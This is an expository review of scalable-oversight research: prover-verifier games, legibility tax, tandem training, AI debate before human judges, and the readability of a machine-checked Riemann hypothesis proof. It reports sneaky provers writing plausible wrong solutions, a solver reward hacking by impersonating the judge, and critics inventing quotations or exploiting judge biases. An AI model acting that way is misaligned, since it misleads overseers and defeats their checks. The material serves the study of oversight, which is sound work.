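In the main human study, 75 participants had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and made almost 16,000 judgements. Some solutions came from a prover trained only for correct answers. During training, it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

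People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds than in earlier ones. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than before training, and its solutions were about as easy to judge as they had been then. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder to check, and the improvement over the rounds reversed that loss.

None of the wrong solutions in this study came from the sneaky prover. The evidence on deliberately deceptive solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions started fairly high but fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because everyone saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the fall, but practice can't, since it would have made people better at the later rounds.

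Other evidence suggests that the sneaky solutions became more deceptive. When GPT-4 graded them piece by piece, the average piece became more valid, while the worst piece stayed bad. In one late example, 1,150 square feet need painting and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough, but a reader with 45 seconds might well accept 3.25 because it looks plausible and is rounded up correctly.

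The helpful and sneaky provers were also the same network with different prompts, so a developer who releases the helpful prover also releases the ability to write the sneaky solutions. Early in training, a very small model could tell their solutions apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance. This is good for training the verifier, which can no longer rely on style, but an overseer can't rely on style either.

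The roles don't have to share a network. To test the finished verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that were only sneaky. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three kinds of attack after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Smaller verifiers took several more rounds to become that robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the sneaky prover private and use it to train models that find errors. It could also supply practice material for human reviewers, who rarely get to study convincing wrong solutions to problems with known answers.

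### The legibility tax

Training for checkable solutions reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

Developers have a reason not to accept this loss of accuracy, since a drop of 20 points would be a serious defect on many tasks. But the loss may come from the design of the experiment, in which the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. A mathematician who had to write a publishable proof at the first attempt, without scratch paper, would also solve fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution.

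Kim and Lee (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a *solver* for correctness and then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrote the solver's solutions in either a faithful role, which required keeping the solver's answer, or a sneaky role, which required arguing for a wrong one. They gave the sneaky translator the right answer so that it could avoid it.

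They also change the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept a solution if its answer is right, but the translator no longer has to be right about every problem:

completeness: if *c*(*x*, τ(*x*)) = 1, then *v*(*x*, τ(*x*)) = 1

where τ(*x*) is the faithful translation of the solver's solution. This is a sensible change, because a model can give checkable solutions to the problems it can solve and still fail at others.

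The translator's reward depends on *v*′, the verifier's score for a translation relative to its scores for the other translations of the same solution. An average score gives *v*′ = 0.

| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer does not suit the role | −2 |
| Answer suits the role, score average or lower | −2 |
| Sneaky role, wrong answer, score above average | *v*′ |
| Faithful role, solver right, score above average | *v*′ |
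| Faithful role, solver wrong, score above average | −*v*′ |

The last row only partly discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing. Each group has four translations, so *v*′ can't exceed about 1.7, and a penalty of −*v*′ is always milder than the −2 for a below-average score. The translator's reward is therefore highest when its translation is slightly more convincing than average, which leaves the verifier to catch the solver's mistakes.

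Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the translators then respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and both completeness and soundness hold. Soundness holds because a perfect verifier would make no errors, so the verifier can't be making any at equilibrium. If it would still accept some wrong solution, the sneaky translator could get a higher reward by writing that solution, so the game would not be in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training real networks will reach this equilibrium.

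The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, one prover | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the scores of 57.0% and 56.9% were almost guaranteed to be close. A translator that copied the solver's text would have scored just as well. The comparison with the older method is also less impressive than it looks. Kim and Lee didn't let the older method's prover reason before writing its solution, which they say may be another main cause of its low score.

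The experiment doesn't establish that the translations are easier for people to check, because Kim and Lee tested no human readers. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Separating the two jobs is still a good idea, and it removes the most obvious cause of the tax. But a translation may not show how the model reached its answer. "Faithful" here means only that the final answers match, so the translator may justify the answer with reasoning the solver never used.

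### Handing over in the middle

In *tandem training*, a weaker model writes part of the solution instead of judging it once it is finished. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) pairs the model being trained, the *senior*, with a weaker *junior* that doesn't change. For each word, one of the two is picked at random to write it. If the final answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write as it did. The senior therefore has to write things that the junior can continue without ruining the solution, and nobody has to define in advance what makes a solution clear.

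In the main test, the senior was a version of Llama 2 trained on grade-school mathematics. It solved 39% of the test problems, and the junior solved 24%. The senior used a notation with double angle brackets, as in «48/2=24», which the junior did not normally use. After 20 training updates, the share of answers with this notation had fallen from 99% to 0%, and accuracy was 33%. When the senior trained without the junior, the share stayed at 99%. In other tests, the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior learned to switch to the junior's language.

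The simple training algorithm, rather than a legibility tax, probably caused at least part of the drop from 39% to 33%, because accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a better algorithm on competition mathematics. The junior was a copy of the senior from before training. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, alone and when the two models took turns writing reasoning steps.

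| Training | Alone | Taking turns | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, for correctness | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for drifting from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training reduced accuracy little or not at all here, whereas simply holding the senior close to the junior reduced it by about five points. The gain from taking turns was only 2.3 points, and each figure has a standard error of about that size. Both seniors attempted the same problems, so the comparison is more precise than those errors suggest. Solutions had more headings and bold labels after ordinary training, and more phrases connecting one step to the next after tandem training.

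*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) cuts off a model's reasoning once, at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and rewards the model if a smaller one can finish the problem. Accuracy was 77.0% on one set of mathematics problems, up from 76.2% with training for correctness alone, and 92.0% on another, up from 89.4%, so writing for a weaker partner may improve a model's own reasoning. But the reward has no penalty for stating the answer before the cut, which would help the smaller model without making the reasoning clearer.

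None of these experiments had human partners, and a model can continue a solution without understanding it. Jiao and colleagues point out that a junior may succeed by correcting errors or partly solving the problem itself. Being able to continue a solution may not even mean being able to check it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected reasoning from 12 models and measured how well small models could finish it. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th on this measure. On mathematics, small models also checked solutions more accurately when the reasoning came from higher-ranked models. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models didn't know the facts they had to check.

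### What a reader who checks every step still lacks

Suppose a model argues that an invoice function is safe by tracing the request `../passwords.txt` through the code until the function refuses it. A reviewer can confirm each step in under a minute. But the steps don't explain why the program has to work out the file's real location before checking whether access is allowed, so the reviewer may approve another function that does the check first.

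This reviewer has some of Hills's six abilities. They can follow the explanation and draw the conclusion from the reason given, but they can't yet do the same for a related case or say what would change the answer.

A reviewer also can't reject a step that the explanation leaves out. Suppose another function checks that a path starts with `/srv/invoices`, without the final slash, and the model traces three dangerous requests that the function does refuse. Every step is right, but the function will still hand over files from `/srv/invoices-old`. A reviewer who knows why the slash matters would ask about it, but one who only checks the written steps has no reason to.

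The reader may also be checking the answer to the wrong question. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a model trained to write provably correct programs can earn reward by weakening what it has to prove. For example, it might assume that no file name contains two dots. The proof would be valid, so an automatic checker would accept it, but it wouldn't cover the attack that the check is meant to stop. The paper's remedy is a separate audit that can overrule the verifier, but someone has to know what the audit should look for.

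In the extreme case, the verifier in an interactive proof learns nothing except that the claim is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines a proof as *zero-knowledge* if a simulator could produce almost the same exchange of messages without the prover. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green one that are otherwise identical. They hide the balls, swap them or not at random, and ask a friend whether they swapped. A friend who was only guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, the colour-blind person has strong grounds to believe that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

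A reader can therefore check a solution without gaining any understanding from it. In practice they will usually gain some, since a clear solution gives them something to learn from. But Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether their checkers became better at judging problems without a solution in view, and they didn't tell the checkers which judgements had been right. The verifier in the game received this feedback for every solution it trained on. People who received the same feedback on sneaky solutions might learn a good deal, particularly if someone also explained each error.

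### When checking is enough

Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding. For a single decision, they are right whenever the check is good enough. An overseer can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without understanding how the model found them. An overseer who has to approve a thousand functions can't study each one, and would do better with a reliable check than with an excellent explanation of every function.

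*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person's checks justify accepting a claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. For example, a conference organiser could check a schedule against randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 5% chance of finding the violation. It would take 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be quicker.

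Random checks are more useful when a single mistake affects many possible tests. To check that matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*, a person can pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and if *C* is wrong, each comparison has at least a 50% chance of exposing it. Five comparisons, each with a new random list, reduce the chance of missing the error to about 3% or less.

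People also make mistakes while checking. Suppose a person wrongly reports a failure in 2% of checks and rejects the claim at the first failure. A correct matrix product would pass five checks about 90% of the time, but a correct schedule would pass 59 checks only 30% of the time. More checking improves soundness but reduces completeness, and tiredness makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues derived such limits mathematically, without human participants, so the error rates of real reviewers are still unknown.

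In theory, a weak verifier can check very large computations. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses proofs with one prover in which the verifier's running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the problem. These proofs are sound even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. But such results apply to precisely defined computations, and much of what overseers judge isn't defined that precisely.

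Outside those cases, checking depends on knowledge that the solution may not supply. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model questioned another about its answers and then judged them. The verdicts separated good answers from bad ones on graduate-level science questions, particularly in chemistry and physics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many fields, the verdicts were close to chance, which the paper attributes to the verifier's lack of knowledge. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know that `realpath` follows links to other folders can't check a step that depends on it, even if the model writes the step clearly.

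Checking is enough for an overseer when the question is the right one, the check is hard to fool, and the overseer won't have to judge later cases without it. Someone still has to understand the subject well enough to establish the first two conditions. In a software company, a few security engineers might decide what every file-path proof must show and look for ways around that requirement. Other reviewers could then rely on the check and consult those engineers only when a function did something the check wasn't designed for.

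## Debate between models before a human judge

In a debate, a second model looks for the mistakes that the checker in a prover-verifier game has to find alone. Two models argue for different answers, or one defends an answer while the other attacks it, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018, rewarding whichever debater convinces the judge. Experiments suggest that an opponent can help people reject persuasive falsehoods. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether a debate also helps people judge the next question on their own.

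### Why an opponent might help

The function whose path check lacks the final slash refuses `../passwords.txt`. A model might call the function safe for that reason, and a reviewer who checks only that refusal will agree. Rewarding a second model for changing the reviewer's mind encourages it to look for what the first left out. It could point out that `../invoices-old/march.pdf` gets through, which the reviewer can confirm in seconds.

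Let *q* be the chance that the judge rejects a wrong answer after hearing the case against it, and *f* the chance that the judge rejects a right answer after hearing the case against that. Then

win rate when defending right answers = 1 − *f*

win rate when defending wrong answers = 1 − *q*

so training favours right answers as long as *q* is larger than *f*. If *q* is 70% and *f* is 20%, right answers win 80% of debates and wrong ones win 30%. Supporters of debate expect *q* to stay above *f* even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, because it should be easier to demonstrate a real flaw than to invent a convincing one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, since that is the answer training will find.

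Debate could also handle arguments too long for the judge to read. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with 1,024 steps. The model defending it states the result at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds one step is left for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle a very large class of problems by debate, as Guan and Hou (2026) explain in *When Debate Fails*. But because the judge in this example sees only one of the 1,024 steps, they can settle the case efficiently while learning little about the subject.

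To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned. The judge can usually ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a model also tries to please a judge without an opponent to contradict it.

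### When the judge cannot see the evidence

These experiments need judges who know less than the debaters. Early ones often created this gap by hiding a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read, and let them show the judge quotations that software had confirmed were genuine. They found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of set-up with language models as debaters. Debate helped there too, and people were more accurate judges than models.

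Debate has an advantage when the judge cannot see the text, because a debater can quote the sentence that settles the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge reason about it. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) hid nothing from the judges, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered without it. A code reviewer is in much the same position as those judges, able to see all the code but possibly unsure what to look for.

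Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps in such cases. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The solver and the critic could each take the position they preferred. Debate beat consultancy in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than they did with consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often.

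In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions less once there was a critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, for example, a judge can learn whether this is true by tracing that input through the program, but not by merely noting the objection. Five combinations are too few to separate these conditions from general differences in ability. Still, debate seems to work best for judges who can check the claims made in it. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

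### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers often already have views about the question they are judging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had scientific sources to cite. The judges could ask questions over three rounds. The last two rows of the table combine figures that the paper gives separately for consultants who agreed with the judge and those who disagreed.

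| Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy (448) | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, consultant right (218) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, consultant wrong (230) | 61% | 37% |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 before rounding. The average change under consultancy was small because two large shifts nearly canceled out. People moved more than 20 points toward the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their recovery rate against a wrong consultant was only 37%.

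The comparison also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right on more than about 70% of claims, they would be correct more often than with debate, but would still accept most of the consultant's errors. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 for sceptics, which could be chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which people had weaker opinions. Its ten topics were scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants next chose between two specific statements, for example that the United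 States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant.

The study had 507 participants in five experiments. The table covers the three in which people judged alone.

| | Consultancy | Debate, same question afterwards | Debate, related question afterwards |
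|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 | 89 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence before (0–100) | 57.4 | 58.2 | 53.1 |
| Confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 | 57.1 |
| *p*-value for accuracy, corrected | 1.0 | 0.028 | 1.0 |

The middle column is good evidence that debate helps people correct themselves. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. Under consultancy, people switched about equally often in both directions (16 of 39 and 18 of 41), yet their confidence rose the most.

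The improvement is less impressive than it looks because this group happened to start well below the others, and its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Debate corrected many mistakes, but the judges were still unreliable.

Models had mixed results as judges. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already and had little to gain. Rahman and colleagues had found that models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates more accurately than people did (78.5% against 70.1%). So far, a model judge's response to a debate is a poor guide to how a person would respond.

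### Does the benefit carry over to another question?

The last column of the table comes closest to measuring understanding. People read a debate on one question, then answered a different question on the same topic without seeing a debate about it. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

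Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues state that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics". Their data are compatible with this but do not establish it.

Because the two questions were different, the researchers could not count how many people corrected a particular answer, so they compared the final score with chance. Fifty-two of the 89 participants were right. If everyone had guessed, a result at least this far from half would occur about 14% of the time. The reported *p* of 1.0 is higher because the researchers corrected it for the number of tests they ran. Their method multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, with a ceiling of 1. The corrected value means that the experiment provides no good evidence that people learned something, but it doesn't prove that they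 learned nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the final score, from 49% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Carro and colleagues also point out that people did about as well on the related question (58.4%) as others did on the debated one (57.6%). But the groups were too small to show that accuracy was equal on the two questions. The confidence interval includes accuracy up to 13 points lower on the related question than on the debated one, and a gap of about 8 points would put accuracy on the related question at chance.

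No group answered both questions without reading a debate. The researchers assigned the questions at random, which should even out their difficulty on average, but with 89 people the second set could easily have been a little easier.

The whole improvement came from people who initially believed the false general statement. Their score rose from 31.3% before the debate to 47.9% on the related question, which is about the level of guessing, and their confidence barely changed. Those who initially believed the true statement went from 73.2% to 70.7%. The debate may have made the first group doubt a false belief without giving them much to replace it with.

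Even a clear improvement would show only a modest kind of learning. The researchers told the debaters to argue consistently with the general statements, and one debate mentions that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Anyone who remembers this can infer that the accident in 2000 might well have involved a commercial flight. The fact is useful, but learning it may not make them better at spotting a bad argument about aviation, let alone about quantum computers.

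A larger experiment could settle the matter. If each person answers one related question, scored right or wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5. By the rule for sample sizes, detecting a difference of 8 percentage points between people who read a debate and people who didn't would then require 16 × (0.5 / 0.08)², or 625, people per group. Asking each person several related questions would reduce that number considerably.

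### Training models to debate

Debaters trained against a judge may behave quite differently from models that are only prompted to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate itself and found that this made the judge more accurate. Earlier work had failed to show a significant improvement.

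Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate prevents *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. One model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both the solver, which answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic, which argues against the solution. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For the debates, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

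| Source of the solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The gain of two points is small, but the critic also kept accuracy near its peak, which is more important. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the solver's reward kept rising. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Developers who have no known answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

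This success required limits on the critic. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. In the terms used earlier, it had found a way to raise *f*. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by capping critiques at 150 words, but the cap also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

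The critic's instructions had little effect once training began. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but it was rewarded for winning and learned to quibble over ambiguous wording either way. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, though the solver also began using capital letters and making accusations. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy also rose during debate training, while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

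In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing a weaker judge model of the truth, whether or not the solution was right. The critic improved slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained only to do that. It apparently had more trouble persuading the judge of the truth than finding it. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. The same problem could limit any explainer whose reward comes from a weak model.

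### Exploiting the judge's habits

None of this training used human judges, but debaters could exploit people's habits too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

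The experiment tests debate under unfavourable conditions. The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one model judge and had pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they added the device, so the opponent could not object to the fallacy or translate the jargon. A trained opponent would have a reason to do both. But a trained debater would also find more effective tricks than the four the researchers chose.

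Errors that many judges share are more dangerous than random ones. Random errors help both sides about equally, but if judges consistently trust technical language, training will teach debaters to use it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

Carro and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by combining the verdicts of three people who read the same debate. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Letting people discuss the question did not measurably improve accuracy. Panels of identical models did worse when they had to reach a consensus, and models in a correct minority switched answers more often than models in a wrong one.

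An earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), had models debate moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. The models won more often when they defended the position they had consistently chosen beforehand. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it preferred those that went against the debater's own position, particularly for clarity and relevance, which suggests that honest arguments are not necessarily clearer.

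The rater was GPT-5-chat, so people might rate the arguments differently, and the questions had no right answers. But the result is another reason not to treat clarity as a sign of sincerity. Arguing for a position it would not choose may make a model argue more carefully.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater may also be able to win without exploiting any weakness in the judge. Suppose it supports a false conclusion with 100 claims, one of which is false, and its opponent can't identify which. Even if the opponent correctly rejects the conclusion, it has a 1% chance of picking the false claim if it can attack only one. Guan and Hou attribute the discovery of this *obfuscated arguments* problem to Beth Barnes in 2020. The problem undermines the hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell, since a muddled argument can be easy to write and very hard to refute.

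In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) respond by changing the opponent's role. A *prover* breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it rates as most inaccurate and breaks that claim down the same way. This continues until the claims are simple enough to check.

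The estimator can assign the conclusion a low probability without finding the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover gains little by proving one claim, since the estimator had already given that claim a 99% chance.

An honest prover could face the same doubt. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions hold under small changes in the probabilities of their parts. A prover with a true conclusion but only a long, fragile chain of reasoning for it may not be able to win.

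Guan and Hou tried to train models to play this game using questions about long passages, but the training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often broke claims into parts that had little to do with them. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they argue that the failure was not due to scale alone. That is hard to establish with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which were too weak to play the game properly.

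Other evidence is difficult to divide into separate claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate has no good way to combine related pieces of evidence. Suppose a model calls a function safe because an earlier reviewer approved it, a test suite passed and the documentation describes the check. If the reviewer and the test writer both relied on the documentation, this is closer to one piece of evidence than three. Each claim could survive a challenge, and the model could still be much too confident in its conclusion.

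### What a debate would need in order to teach

Like a good lesson, a debate can put a right answer next to a wrong one and explain the error. Education researchers have found that wrong solutions teach more when someone explains what is wrong with them. But the debaters earn reward only for the verdict. Once the critic has won by showing that `../invoices-old/march.pdf` gets through, it earns nothing more for explaining why the missing slash matters or where else the same mistake might occur.

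Developers could pay for that explanation by adding a term for what the judge can do afterwards:

solver's reward = *r* + μ*g*

critic's reward = (1 − *r*) + μ*g*

Here *r* is the share of verdicts for the solver, *g* is the judge's normalised gain on related cases when the debate is hidden, and μ is the weight given to that gain. Rewarding the gain would also make spurious objections less attractive to the critic. Suppose a misleading critique raises the critic's share of verdicts by 0.2 but reduces *g* from 0.3 to 0. The critique is no longer worthwhile once μ exceeds 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

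Choosing μ would be difficult. If it is too low, a debater with a false answer will still hide the lesson that would expose the error. If it is very high, neither debater has much reason to compete for the verdict, and the judge can no longer rely on each to challenge the other. It might be safer to leave the debate unchanged and have another model explain the decisive point after the verdict. Developers could train that model on the judge's later accuracy, as in the experiments with tutors.

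Judges also need to find out whether they were right. In Carro and colleagues' procedure, people answered the final question without learning which side of the debate had told the truth. Of those who answered the same question again after reading the debate, 42% still chose the wrong answer. More practice without feedback could make such people more familiar with a false argument and more confident in it. On practice cases with known answers, the software could reveal the right answer and prompt the judge to name the claim that should have decided the case.

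To test whether such a debate teaches reviewers, researchers could follow the one about invoices by asking them to review a function that admits anyone whose email address ends in `example.com`. Reviewers who understood the missing slash should see that `mallory@notexample.com` would get in, while those who learned only that `invoices-old` is a risky folder would probably approve the function.

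## Turning machine-checked proofs into prose people can follow

After a debate, an overseer may still wonder whether the right side won. A proof in Lean leaves almost no doubt that it is correct, because a computer has checked every step. If people still struggle with the proof, they are struggling to understand it. This makes mathematics a good place to see what an explanation adds to a correct answer. In 2026, AI systems began producing correct answers faster than mathematicians could explain them.

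### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

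Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling every file and confirming that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the main theorems. None of these checks found an error.

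On the day of release, readers could learn that the Riemann hypothesis is true and look up any step of the proof, but they could not easily find out which steps contained the new idea, why it worked or what else it might prove. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of the proof would probably turn out to be unnecessary.

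He was soon proved right about the length. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. By Rubinstein's count, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, puts the readable edition at 478,000 lines. On either count, it is several times as long as the compact edition, so Sernau's team apparently didn't expect the shortest proof to be the easiest to read.

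To make a proof much shorter, someone usually has to reorganise the argument rather than trim it. According to Dehaye, volunteers trimmed the original by about a fifth within a week, but the rewritten, readable edition was 29 times shorter than their trimmed version. People then merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, and its length hardly changed. *LeanPolish* (2026) reports that its tool, which shortens proofs through small automatic edits, removed only 2.7% of the text from one AI system's proofs and 1.2% from another's.

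### What people want from a proof

The mathematician William Thurston considered this situation in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which Ng (2026) quotes at length in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*. Thurston recalled the controversial computer proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, a result known as the four-colour theorem. He thought people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few really doubted the proof. More generally, he wrote that "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," a line that Bessis (2026) uses as an epigraph in *The fall of the theorem economy*.

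Thurston expected the work of formalising mathematics to simplify and clarify the subject, but he thought the most important proofs were the ones people can follow and check.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a reader can work through the argument alone. This requires that the proof be intelligible and that mathematicians be able to share its ideas. On this view, millions of lines that nobody can follow do not serve the purpose of a proof.

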